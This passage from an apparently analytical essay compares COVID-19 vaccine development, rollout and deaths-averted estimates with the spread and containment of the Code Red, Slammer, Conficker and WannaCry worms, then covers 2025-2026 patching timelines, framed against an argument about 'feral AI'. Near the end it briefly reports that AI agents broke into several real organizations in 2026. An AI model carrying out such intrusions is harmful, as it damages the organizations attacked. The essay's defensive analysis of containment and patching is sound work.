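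| More follow-up and official review | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days. Even an instant design would have brought the vaccine forward only from 18 to 16 December.

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech finished slightly earlier. On 9 November they announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective, and Britain authorized it on 2 December. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a clinical trial to 8 December. China and Russia had allowed some use of their own vaccines by August, without results from large trials.

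### What made eleven months possible

Some of the research behind the vaccines was years old. Researchers studying SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had found that the spike protein changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and that the most useful antibodies recognize the earlier shape. By 2017 they knew how to hold the protein in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids. Moderna and Pfizer both used this change. Benjamin and colleagues leave such research out of their estimate of what the vaccines cost, because governments had already paid for it.

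The manufacturing methods were also reusable. To make an mRNA vaccine against a new virus, a company changes the genetic sequence and keeps most of the process. Oxford University's vaccine used a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry the spike gene, and Oxford had already tested the same carrier in people in a MERS vaccine.

Companies then overlapped steps that they normally take in sequence. A company usually finishes a trial and studies the results before deciding whether to pay for the next one. In 2020 companies prepared large trials while small ones were still running, and regulators read the data as it came in. The main risk was financial, because the large trials still enrolled tens of thousands of people and American regulators still wanted at least two months of safety data on half of them before authorizing a vaccine.

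Factories also started production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, a risk that a company spending only its own money would hesitate to take. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing, making and delivering the vaccines in their first year of use cost $79.4 billion. Advance purchases account for $42.7 billion of this, and public and nonprofit investment for $13.2 billion. Companies and other private investors put in $14.1 billion. If the vaccines had failed, much of the money would have bought doses nobody could use.

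The last condition was an epidemic large enough to test the vaccines quickly. Pfizer's final analysis included 170 cases of COVID-19 among some 43,000 volunteers, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. The groups were about the same size, so the estimated efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

The time it takes to collect that many cases depends on how common the disease is. If 20,000 people receive a placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, a trial collects 160 placebo cases in about seven weeks. If 0.05% fall ill each month, it takes 16 months. The trial would not have been practical in New Zealand, which had suppressed the virus. Ebola researchers had already faced this problem when epidemics faded before they could finish, or even start, a trial. Successful containment gives researchers more time to develop a vaccine but makes the final test slower, unless the disease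 is still common somewhere else.

### Most of the world waited longer

Authorizing vaccines did little for people who could not get a dose. High-income countries as a group had given half their people a first dose by about the middle of 2021, some seven months after vaccination began. In low-income countries, the share was still only about a third in 2024.

According to Watson and colleagues, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021, a year after vaccinations began, compared with 30% in lower-middle-income countries and under 4% in low-income countries. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply. COVAX, the international program meant to share vaccines fairly, also received doses late or close to expiry, and some manufacturers did not deliver the doses they had promised. In many countries, some people who could get a vaccine did not want it.

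COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting this target everywhere would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths, and that meeting WHO's target of 40% would have prevented about 599,000 more. In low-income countries, meeting the 40% target would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented.

Benjamin and colleagues write that many poorer countries had not begun vaccinating most of their people when the Delta variant spread in mid-2021, and that many countries in sub-Saharan Africa still had low coverage when Omicron arrived late that year. By then, much of the population had already gained immunity by catching the disease.

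### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Watson and colleagues modeled transmission in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and fitted the model to actual deaths. They then ran it without vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times.

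In 2025 John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues published a much lower estimate of 2.5 million lives saved, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, from the first vaccinations to October 2024. *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, on the website of the European HIV patients' group EATG, reports that 90% of the people saved were 60 or older.

The gap between the two estimates is wider when they are compared over similar months. According to HealthDay, Ioannidis and his colleagues placed 57% of the lives saved in the Omicron period, which began as Watson and colleagues' year was ending. That leaves about 1.1 million for the earlier period. Watson and colleagues' estimates for roughly the same months are 13 to 18 times as large.

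Two differences in method explain part of the gap. Many countries undercount deaths from COVID-19, so Watson and colleagues' estimate differs by more than 5 million depending on whether it is based on reported or excess deaths. Their model also counts indirect protection, which people get when those around them are vaccinated and less likely to infect them. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that counting only direct protection gives a lower bound on the total, as long as the indirect effect is not harmful. But 79% of the deaths prevented in Watson and colleagues' model were prevented directly. If the same share applies to their lower estimate, direct protection alone still prevented about 11 million deaths.

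Most of the gap must therefore come from different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines, how many of those would have died, and how well the vaccines protected them. Ioannidis told EATG's source that early studies overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, took little account of how quickly it waned, and used less credible fatality rates.

The plausibility of Watson and colleagues' higher estimate depends heavily on the virus's fatality rate. The estimate implies that 31.4 million people would have died in a year without vaccines, or 0.5% of the roughly 6.3 billion people in the countries they modeled. If the virus killed 0.25% of the people it infected, it could not have caused that many deaths even by infecting everyone in those countries once.

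Watson and colleagues assumed that without vaccines people would have mixed just as much as they did in 2021. On that assumption, vaccines prevented 8.0 million deaths in high-income countries in one year, although those countries had only about 2.5 million excess deaths in the entire pandemic up to then. As hospitals filled, people would surely have stayed home more and governments would have tightened restrictions. The figure is best read as the number who would have died if people had lived as they did in 2021 but without vaccines. With more cautious behavior, fewer people would have died, but restrictions would have been longer or harsher. Benjamin and colleagues don't count the freedom to relax restrictions, so they think they probably underestimate the benefits of vaccination.

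In Watson and colleagues' model, about 11.6 million people died in that first year despite the vaccines. If the lower estimate of 1.1 million deaths prevented is right, vaccination reduced the total by less than a tenth. That seems low because the vaccines went first to the people most likely to die, though in many countries the worst waves came before those people could get a dose. Sevilla and colleagues give a third estimate of 4.1 million, a figure that Benjamin and colleagues attribute largely to the use of reported cases. The true number for the first year is probably several million, but it is hard to be more exact without knowing what people would have done if there had been no vaccine.

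### Variants and updated boosters

SARS and smallpox did not evolve to escape the measures used against them. SARS-CoV-2 changed repeatedly while countries were vaccinating:

| Variant | Earliest known samples | WHO named it a variant of concern | First vaccine updated for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | September 2020 | 18 December 2020 | None before Delta replaced it |
| Delta | October 2020 | 11 May 2021 | None before Omicron replaced it |
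| Omicron BA.1 | November 2021 | 26 November 2021 | 15 August 2022, in Britain |
| Omicron BA.5 | Early 2022 | Included under Omicron | 31 August 2022, in the United States |

Alpha and Delta appeared before any country had begun mass vaccination, so they did not evolve to escape it. Both spread mainly because they were more transmissible. Manufacturers made and tested vaccines against some of the early variants, but the original vaccines still worked well enough that health authorities kept using them.

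Omicron had more than 30 changes in its spike protein and could infect many people who were already immune. Scientists detected it within a few weeks of the collection of its earliest known samples. But cases doubled every two or three days at first, and within about two months Omicron was the most common variant in most of the world.

Britain authorized the first Omicron booster 262 days after WHO announced the variant. It had authorized the original vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, so updating an existing vaccine saved only about two months.

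Again, design caused little of the delay. Pfizer and Moderna began testing Omicron boosters in people in late January 2022, but vaccinating volunteers and measuring their antibodies took until June. By then BA.1 had disappeared from most countries and BA.5 was taking over. On 30 June the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to target BA.4 and BA.5, which share a spike protein, and it authorized the new boosters 62 days later. It moved that quickly because it accepted trials of the BA.1 booster and tests in mice instead of waiting for a human trial of the new version. Regulators handle the yearly changes to flu vaccines in a similar way.

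An updated vaccine is well matched to the virus only if the variant it targets remains common for longer than the update takes to produce. BA.1 was the leading variant for about three months, but its booster took nearly nine months. The BA.5 booster was better matched, since BA.5 remained the leading variant in the United States until November. Variants were usually replaced before their boosters arrived, but even a late booster can help, because it restores antibody levels and later variants resemble earlier ones.

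The virus's adaptation time, in the terms used for the other cases, was a little under a year. The earliest Omicron samples date from eleven months after the first dose outside a trial, or about 70 generations of five days each. Variola went through more than 200 generations during the intensive smallpox campaign without escaping the vaccine. The comparison is rough because most of the immunity that Omicron faced in southern Africa came from earlier infections. It is still the clearest evidence among these diseases against the second step of the argument from epidemics, because the virus kept up with people who were learning quickly, even though it changed only by random mutation.

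### Protection against infection and against severe illness

Omicron did far more damage to one kind of protection than to another. Suppose a vaccine reduces the risk of infection by a fraction *I*, and reduces the risk of severe illness among people who are infected anyway by a fraction *S*. Its total protection against severe illness is then

1 − (1 − I) × (1 − S).

Early figures from a large South African health insurer show that when Omicron arrived, vaccine protection against infection fell much more than protection against hospital admission among people who became infected. Before Omicron, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine gave about 80% protection against infection and 93% against admission overall. During the first weeks of Omicron, these fell to 33% and 70%. The figures imply that among people who became infected, vaccination reduced the risk of admission by about 65% before Omicron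 and 55% afterward.

The body needs plenty of antibodies that fit the current spike protein to prevent an infection. Antibody levels decline within months, and the existing antibodies fitted Omicron's spike poorly. Some immune cells recognize many parts of the protein, most of which were unchanged in Omicron. These cells usually cannot stop an infection from starting, but they can limit it.

A vaccine helps contain an epidemic mainly by preventing infections. If it prevents 80% of infections and 80% of people are vaccinated, it reduces transmission by 64%, assuming that people mix evenly and that vaccinated people who get infected are as infectious as anyone else. With an R0 of 3, as in the examples for the original virus, R falls to 1.08, so a small additional measure would end the outbreak. With an R0 of 5, a cautious figure for Delta, R falls only to 1.8. If the vaccine also prevents only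 33% of infections, R is about 3.7. Vaccination alone could not contain the virus in any of the later waves, though it still kept many people out of the hospital.

The result resembles the continuing arms race that Boudry predicts for feral AI. By 2024 the virus was much less deadly to a population that had been exposed to it several times. Riedmann, Sprenger and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide estimates of SARS‐CoV‐2 infection fatality rates and numbers needed to vaccinate*, estimate that in Austria that year it killed about 1 in 2,000 of the people it infected. They calculate that preventing one death would take 1,215 vaccinations among people aged 85 or older living outside nursing homes, and about 5.5 million among those under 20.

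Those calculations assume that a new dose reduces the risk of infection by 20% and the risk of death after infection by 15%, which together lower the risk of death by 32%. These figures are deliberately cautious, and more favorable assumptions that raise the total to 61% would roughly halve the number of vaccinations needed. Riedmann and colleagues, who include Ioannidis, also point out that protection against infection wanes quickly, while protection against severe illness lasts much longer. Accumulated immunity had made it less dangerous for vaccines to be one variant behind.

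### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to respond much faster to the next pandemic. The mission aims to make safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days, according to GloPID-R (2026), a network of research funders.

Counting from the publication of the genome, day 100 of the COVID-19 pandemic was 20 April 2020. Moderna gave its first trial dose on day 65, which would have left 35 days for all human testing under the 100-day target. Its large trial alone needed 112 days to produce a first result, so a faster version of the 2020 process would not be enough to meet the target.

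The more promising model is the BA.5 booster, which took 62 days from the FDA's request to authorization. To match that speed with a new virus, scientists would need to have already tested a vaccine against a close relative and to know which immune response predicts protection. Regulators could then accept that response in place of a long trial. This is possible for virus families that researchers have already studied well. For a virus unlike any of them, researchers would still have to wait for enough trial participants to fall ill to tell whether the vaccine works.

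Progress toward the 100-day goal has slowed. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) announced the fifth yearly review of the mission on 27 January and warned that the world's readiness was becoming "increasingly fragile". Outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, had again exposed weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access. The secretariat's summary of the review, *Fifth Implementation Report*, says that cuts to health and research budgets and the closure of major American programs disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines, and that the mission depends on a few funders. Health Policy Watch reported that the secretariat thinks the 100-day goal is not possible in many regions.

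The Ebola outbreak in Congo later in 2026, where the first vaccine trial took more than five months to begin, bore this out.

### American money for mRNA vaccines

The United States has withdrawn much of its support for mRNA, the technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines that were developed fastest. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) canceled a $766 million contract with Moderna, mainly for vaccines against bird flu. On 5 August HHS (2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for medical defenses against pandemics and other emergencies, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists canceled or reduced contracts and proposals that HHS turned down, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi.

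Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He promised to fund "safer, broader vaccine platforms that remain effective even as viruses mutate." He is partly right about COVID-19, because protection against infection fell sharply. But the vaccines kept preventing severe illness, which is most of their value. A broader vaccine would remove the need to update for each variant, but no country has yet licensed one against coronaviruses. Until one is available, the practical alternative is to update vaccines quickly, and mRNA vaccines are among the easiest to update.

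Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, gave a different reason in February 2026. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he said the agency believed in the technology but that companies had earned more than $50 billion from it and "can fund their own research". This argument is fair for vaccines with a steady market, such as those for seasonal flu. It is weaker for pandemic vaccines, because a company can't sell many doses before the virus spreads, and may never sell any. In 2020 governments solved this problem by promising to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work.

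The canceled BARDA projects were worth less than 1% of what the world spent on COVID-19 vaccines through 2021. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that this spending produced at least $4.8 trillion in benefits, using Watson and colleagues' higher estimate of deaths prevented. If all the benefits were one-eighteenth as large, in line with Ioannidis's estimate, they would still be more than three times the cost.

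Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports that Moderna's chief executive said in January that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, citing opposition to immunization among American officials. The FDA then refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, but reversed its decision a week later. According to headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*, an FDA panel has since backed the vaccine unanimously, and a federal court has blocked some of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s other changes to vaccine policy.

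Private money has replaced little of what the government withdrew. Drew Weissman, whose research helped make mRNA vaccines possible, told Undark that the contribution of companies was "very minor" overall. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a public-private partnership, is giving Moderna $54 million, about 7% of the value of the contract the company lost in May 2025.

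## Internet worms from 2001 to 2017: outbreaks faster than human response

Vaccine makers needed months to catch up with each new coronavirus variant, but the remedy for a computer worm often exists before the worm spreads. Most worms enter a computer through a software flaw, and a *patch* is an update that removes the flaw. Microsoft had released the relevant patch weeks or months before each of the four outbreaks below, but many people had not installed it.

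| Worm | Patch released | Doubling time | Detection | First measure that reduced spread | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 days before | 26 to 37 minutes | Same day | Local filters within hours, with little effect | Stopped itself after 14 hours, then returned |
| Slammer, January 2003 | About 6 months before | 8.5 seconds | Within an hour | None in time | Ran out of new machines in about 10 minutes |
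| Conficker, November 2008 | 29 days before | Under 3 hours | About a day | Within 6 weeks | Never complete |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | 59 days before | No agreed figure | Within hours | About 7 hours | Mostly the same day |

### Code Red and its built-in stop

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The Code Red worm began using the flaw on 12 July. Its author meant each copy to try internet addresses at random, but by mistake every copy worked through the same list, so most attempts were wasted.

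A corrected version of the Code Red worm appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in under 14 hours. Their growth curve implies that the number doubled about every 26 minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, give a doubling time of 37 minutes. This may be a mistake, because 37 minutes is almost exactly how long the number takes to grow 2.7-fold on the 2002 curve.

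Network operators responded by hand. Some internet providers blocked web traffic and warned customers whose machines were spreading the worm. The University of California, San Diego, put a filter in front of its research network at 16:30 UTC, when the worm had already infected roughly half of the machines it would eventually infect.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month, and then to flood the White House website with traffic. Defenders could easily disable the flood because it targeted a fixed numerical address. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote that people should be uncomfortable with how much the internet's stability depended on "luck, rather than proactive diligence".

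The pause gave owners 12 days to install the patch. News reports predicted that the worm would return on 1 August, yet in the last week of July the patched share of the machines it had infected rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day. About 32% had the patch when spreading resumed. The worm then infected about 275,000 machines in a day, 23% fewer than in July, so the patching had helped. The patched share climbed to 64% only after this second outbreak. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the affected machines in Britain but 13% of those in China.

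### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. At the initial rate, going from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes.

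Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried. Slammer fit in a single packet of data and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had forecast that a well-designed worm might reach most of its targets in less than 15 minutes. Bradner (2003) observed that Slammer showed even this forecast was too conservative.

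Many networks began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick given that people had to notice the problem on a weekend and change their equipment by hand. But an hour was long enough for more than 400 doublings at Slammer's initial speed. By then almost every vulnerable machine was infected, so the filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the number of infections. The filters were also unusually easy to apply, because Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. Blocking a worm that spread through ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself.

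Slammer's author also made mistakes, but they did little to contain the worm. A faulty random-number generator confined each copy to part of the internet. Because the copies started from different points, together they still covered nearly all of it. The flaw mainly made it harder for researchers to count the infected machines.

Defenders were lucky that Slammer carried no destructive code, since its traffic alone contributed to canceled flights and cash machine failures. They were also lucky that it was conspicuous. Moore, Paxson and colleagues note that if the worm had stopped sending traffic after 10 minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

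### How fast containment has to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated how quickly a defense would have to act to contain a worm. Their model comes from epidemiology. Every machine is either vulnerable or infected, and none recovers. If *i* is the infected share of the machines that were vulnerable at the start, it grows at the rate

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i),

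where β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others while nearly all of them are still vulnerable. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of new machines.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, β is the number of addresses it tries per second multiplied by the chance that an address leads to a vulnerable machine. The simulated Code Red tries 10 addresses a second. About 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses are vulnerable, or one in 12,000, so an infected machine takes about 20 minutes to find another vulnerable one. The simulated worm grows nearly twice as fast as the real Code Red was measured to grow, so the resulting deadlines are somewhat strict.

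The result depends on how long the defenders take to react, how they contain the worm, and how much of the internet takes part. Reaction time includes the time needed to detect an infection, tell the other defenders and switch on the block. The paper compares two containment methods.

The first is to block the addresses of infected machines, which is much like isolating patients. Defenders have to find every infected machine separately, and each one can infect others until they do. Early in the outbreak, therefore,

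R = reaction time ÷ 20 minutes.

If defenders block each machine after 10 minutes, R is 0.5 and the worm dies out. If they take 30 minutes, R is 1.5, and the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

The second method is to filter the worm's content. Once defenders have a *signature*, a pattern of data that identifies the worm, they can block every copy, including those on machines they have not found. This is more like a vaccine that everyone receives at once. The worm spreads freely until then, but one infected machine leads to only about 400 on average in two hours. In the simulations, filtering kept Code Red below 1% of vulnerable machines if defenders reacted within two hours, six times as long as address blocking allowed.

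Filtering would lose this advantage against a worm that disguised every copy differently, because each infected machine would require a new signature. Filtering would then be no better than blocking addresses, and the deadline would fall from two hours to 20 minutes even if the worm spread no faster.

Faster worms also shorten the deadlines. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second, defenders would have to start address blocking within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18 minutes, to limit it to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, filtering would have to start within 2 minutes. The same reasoning applied to Slammer's measured doubling time gives a deadline of about 12 seconds for address blocking. Filtering would have had to start within about 80 seconds to keep Slammer below 1%.

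All these deadlines assume that the whole internet takes part in filtering. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks still let the simulated Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because most traffic passes through those companies. Even the top 100 providers could not contain a worm that tried 100 addresses a second. Their filters could block about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm could still infect 18% of those machines even if the providers reacted instantly.

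Partial measures could stop SARS because patients are no longer infectious once they recover or die. In this model, an infected computer keeps infecting others indefinitely, so filters with any gap only slow the worm's spread. In reality people do clean their machines, so Moore, Shannon and colleagues measured success after 24 hours, their lower estimate of the time specialists would need to produce and distribute a cure. Most owners of machines infected by Code Red took 16 days to remove the flaw.

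Outbreaks this fast imply that containment has to be automatic. One proposal was to limit how often each computer could contact machines it had not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, worms might spread up to ten times more slowly. At a tenth of its actual speed, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds and infected 75,000 machines in about 23 minutes. People still could not have responded in time, but an automatic filter would have had about 13 minutes to start instead of 80 seconds. However, false alarms can cause automatic blocking to cut off healthy machines or legitimate services before anyone has checked.

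### Conficker: an author who answered back

Conficker's author or authors, whom nobody has publicly identified, released four improved versions of the worm in less than five months, while Slammer's author never released one.

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker exploited, and the worm appeared about four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, reports that at 6 p.m. on 20 November about 3,000 infected machines an hour were probing one monitoring network, most of them carrying older worms. By 9 the next morning, the figure was 115,000. Conficker must therefore have doubled in less than three hours on average.

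Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author knew the list in advance and needed to register only one address to control the machines. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could register the addresses first.

At first a few researchers did this one address at a time, partly at their own expense. On 28 January 2009 they set up a shared mailing list. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009), the list eventually included representatives of all eight top-level domains that the worm used, such as .com and .org, whose operators could block addresses faster and more cheaply. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, waived its fees. The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, nearly 12 weeks after the outbreak began, and by then it had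 registered every address on the worm's lists for the next 10 days.

The author adapted to almost everything the defenders did:

| What defenders did | How the author responded |
|---|---|
| Moved an online file that the first version needed to locate its targets, which may have slowed it | Built the file into the second version, released on 29 December 2008 |
| Urged people to install the patch | Added ways to spread through USB drives and weak passwords in the same version |
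| Blocked 250 addresses a day | Added a way to update machines without those addresses, by 16 to 20 February 2009 |
| Kept blocking them | Raised the number to 50,000 a day across more than 100 top-level domains, starting on 1 April |

Researchers spotted the version with 50,000 addresses when it updated a computer that a member of the group had left infected as a decoy (SRI International, 2009). The group then had less than three weeks to enlist registries in more than 100 countries. Most cooperated, though some said they needed a court order first. On both 10 and 17 March, the group failed to register an address it should have blocked, and each time more machines received the new version.

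*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) concludes that blocking addresses does not scale. Conficker's author could change a number in a program, while the defenders had to persuade another hundred organizations to act every day. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so one missed address could reach about 1% of the machines in a day. The new version could also pass updates directly from one machine to another. On 7 April the worm's author used this method to install a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software.

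Nearly everyone interviewed for the Rendon Group's history of the Conficker Working Group thought the working group had kept the worm's author from controlling most of the infected machines. They were judging their own work, and the author does not seem to have tried very hard to regain control. Still, only about a million machines received the new version of the worm. Several million remained on older versions, and the working group continued to block the addresses those versions used. It did much less to clean infected machines, which its members regarded as their biggest failure.

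Of these worms, Conficker offers the best comparison of how fast defenders and attackers learn. Its author usually responded to a new defensive measure within days or weeks, and the defenders took about as long to respond to him. This roughly matches the even race between human programmers that Boudry describes. The worm spread much faster than either side could adapt.

### WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March 2017, and a way to exploit it had been public since April. The worm began to spread on the morning of 12 May and disrupted hospitals in England that day. Europol estimated that it reached more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries.

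Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered. That afternoon the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it, about seven hours after the first known infections. He wanted to count infected machines, much as the Conficker researchers had. But the worm was programmed to shut down if it received a response, so registering the address stopped most of the spread.

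The kill switch was a matter of luck, because the worm's author need not have included one and Hutchins did not know that registering the address would stop the worm. Its quick discovery owed less to luck, because researchers by then routinely registered the addresses that malicious programs tried to contact. Other versions appeared within days. One used a different address, which another researcher soon registered. Another had no kill switch, but its file encryption did not work. Microsoft meanwhile released a patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier.

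### What ended the outbreaks

Slammer stopped spreading because it had almost nothing left to infect. Defenders can take some credit for how few machines were vulnerable. The security company Qualys estimated that about 70% of Windows computers had the Conficker patch in January 2009. If a worm picks addresses at random, protecting 70% of its possible targets makes its doubling time more than three times as long. Patching before an outbreak was probably the most valuable organized response to all four worms, although its successes are hard to see.

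Organized work after an outbreak began did less to limit the first wave. Patching reduced Code Red's second outbreak, and the Conficker Working Group cut the worm's creator off from much of his network. Filtering helped individual networks but came too late to contain Code Red or Slammer. The outbreaks of July 2001 and May 2017 stopped suddenly because of choices the worms' creators had made.

A worm can survive for years on neglected machines, even after people have largely beaten it. In October 2009, almost a year after Conficker appeared, about seven million computers still had it. Such counts are uncertain because a computer's internet address can change, so one machine may be counted more than once. In August 2001 researchers saw Code Red at two million addresses, but at no more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Many owners of machines infected with Conficker ran pirated copies of Windows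 and were less likely to install patches. Monitors were still finding the worm long afterward, and Senki's *Conficker Working Group* warns that an infection now means a network contains very old systems. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

These leftovers were manageable because a worm's methods were fixed, so defenders could take weeks to distribute a patch and still make lasting progress. Conficker's author undid some of that progress 38 days after the worm first appeared by releasing a second version that also spread through USB drives and weak passwords, which let it infect computers that already had the patch.

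The worms therefore adapted only as fast as their authors changed them. Code Red's author took a week to correct the error in the first version, and Conficker's took days to weeks to make each change.

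## Patching and incident response in 2025 and 2026

Owners had at least three weeks to install the patch before each of the four worms struck. Attackers have since become quicker to use new flaws, and the typical organization has become slower to fix them. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organizations, and the dates of those cases show how long people took to notice and stop the break-ins.

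### From a flaw to an installed patch

When someone discovers a software flaw and reports it privately, the software's maker confirms the report, writes a patch and releases it, usually with a public description of the flaw. Each owner of affected machines then has to hear about the patch, find those machines, check that the update won't break anything, install it and often restart them.

Until a flaw's description and patch are released, only people who have found the flaw themselves can use it. Afterward, anyone can study them to work out an attack, so waiting to install the patch becomes more dangerous. A flaw that attackers discover and use before a patch exists is called a *zero-day*.

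CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured how soon new flaws entered the catalog, and the telecom company Verizon measured how well organizations fixed the flaws in it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's data cover about 13,000 organizations and end in October 2025. TechTarget gives the previous year's figures.

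| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the catalog | 8.5 days | 5.0 days |
| Median time for an organization to patch a cataloged flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of cataloged flaws that organizations patched fully | 38% | 26% |
| Cataloged flaws that the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

The last two rows imply that the median organization fully patched about four of these flaws in each year (38% of 11 and 26% of 16). This crude calculation suggests that organizations patched about as much as before but had more flaws to patch.

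The real gap between attackers and owners is probably wider than the difference between 5 and 43 days. A flaw enters the catalog only after someone has noticed an attack, so exploitation starts earlier than the figure in the first row. The 43 days presumably leave out the many flaws that organizations never finished patching. CISO Platform cites another Verizon result, based on more than a billion records, that even in strong security programs, 60% to 70% of instances of cataloged flaws were still open after a week.

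*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's security consulting business Mandiant, gives a more alarming figure (Kutscher, 2026). It estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation is −7 days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. But a few very early attacks can pull a mean down sharply. If attackers exploit three flaws 5 days after the patch and a fourth 43 days before it, the mean is also −7 days, although prompt patching would have helped with three of the four. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Still, it shows that zero-days are common enough in serious attacks that fast installation can't be the only defense.

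### Three days to patch

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered American civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. They had about two weeks under the old rules, according to the software company Automox. CISA (2026) said one reason for the change was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

The deadline depends on four questions. Have attackers already used the flaw? Can strangers reach the machine over a public network? Could an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Would the attacker gain total control or only partial control? CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations, which reduce to these:

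| Exposed to a public network | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if attackers have used the flaw | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
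| No | No | Either | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The first row describes the kind of flaw a worm needs, and it is the only row with a three-day deadline even before anyone has seen an attack. The old two-week deadline would have been short enough for all four worms if everyone had met it, but it is too long if half of the flaws in the catalog were added within five days of publication.

The new rules also let agencies put off much of the work. Paubox reports that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That seems a sensible use of limited staff, provided agencies can tell which flaws are urgent. FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells its providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless evidence shows they can't. Agencies must start following the new deadlines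 by 7 December 2026. The directive does not bind private companies, so its effect on the internet as a whole will be limited.

### Patches compared with vaccines

In some ways a patch is much better than a vaccine. A company can copy it to millions of machines within hours, at almost no cost per copy. A working patch also closes its flaw completely and permanently, while COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection faded within months.

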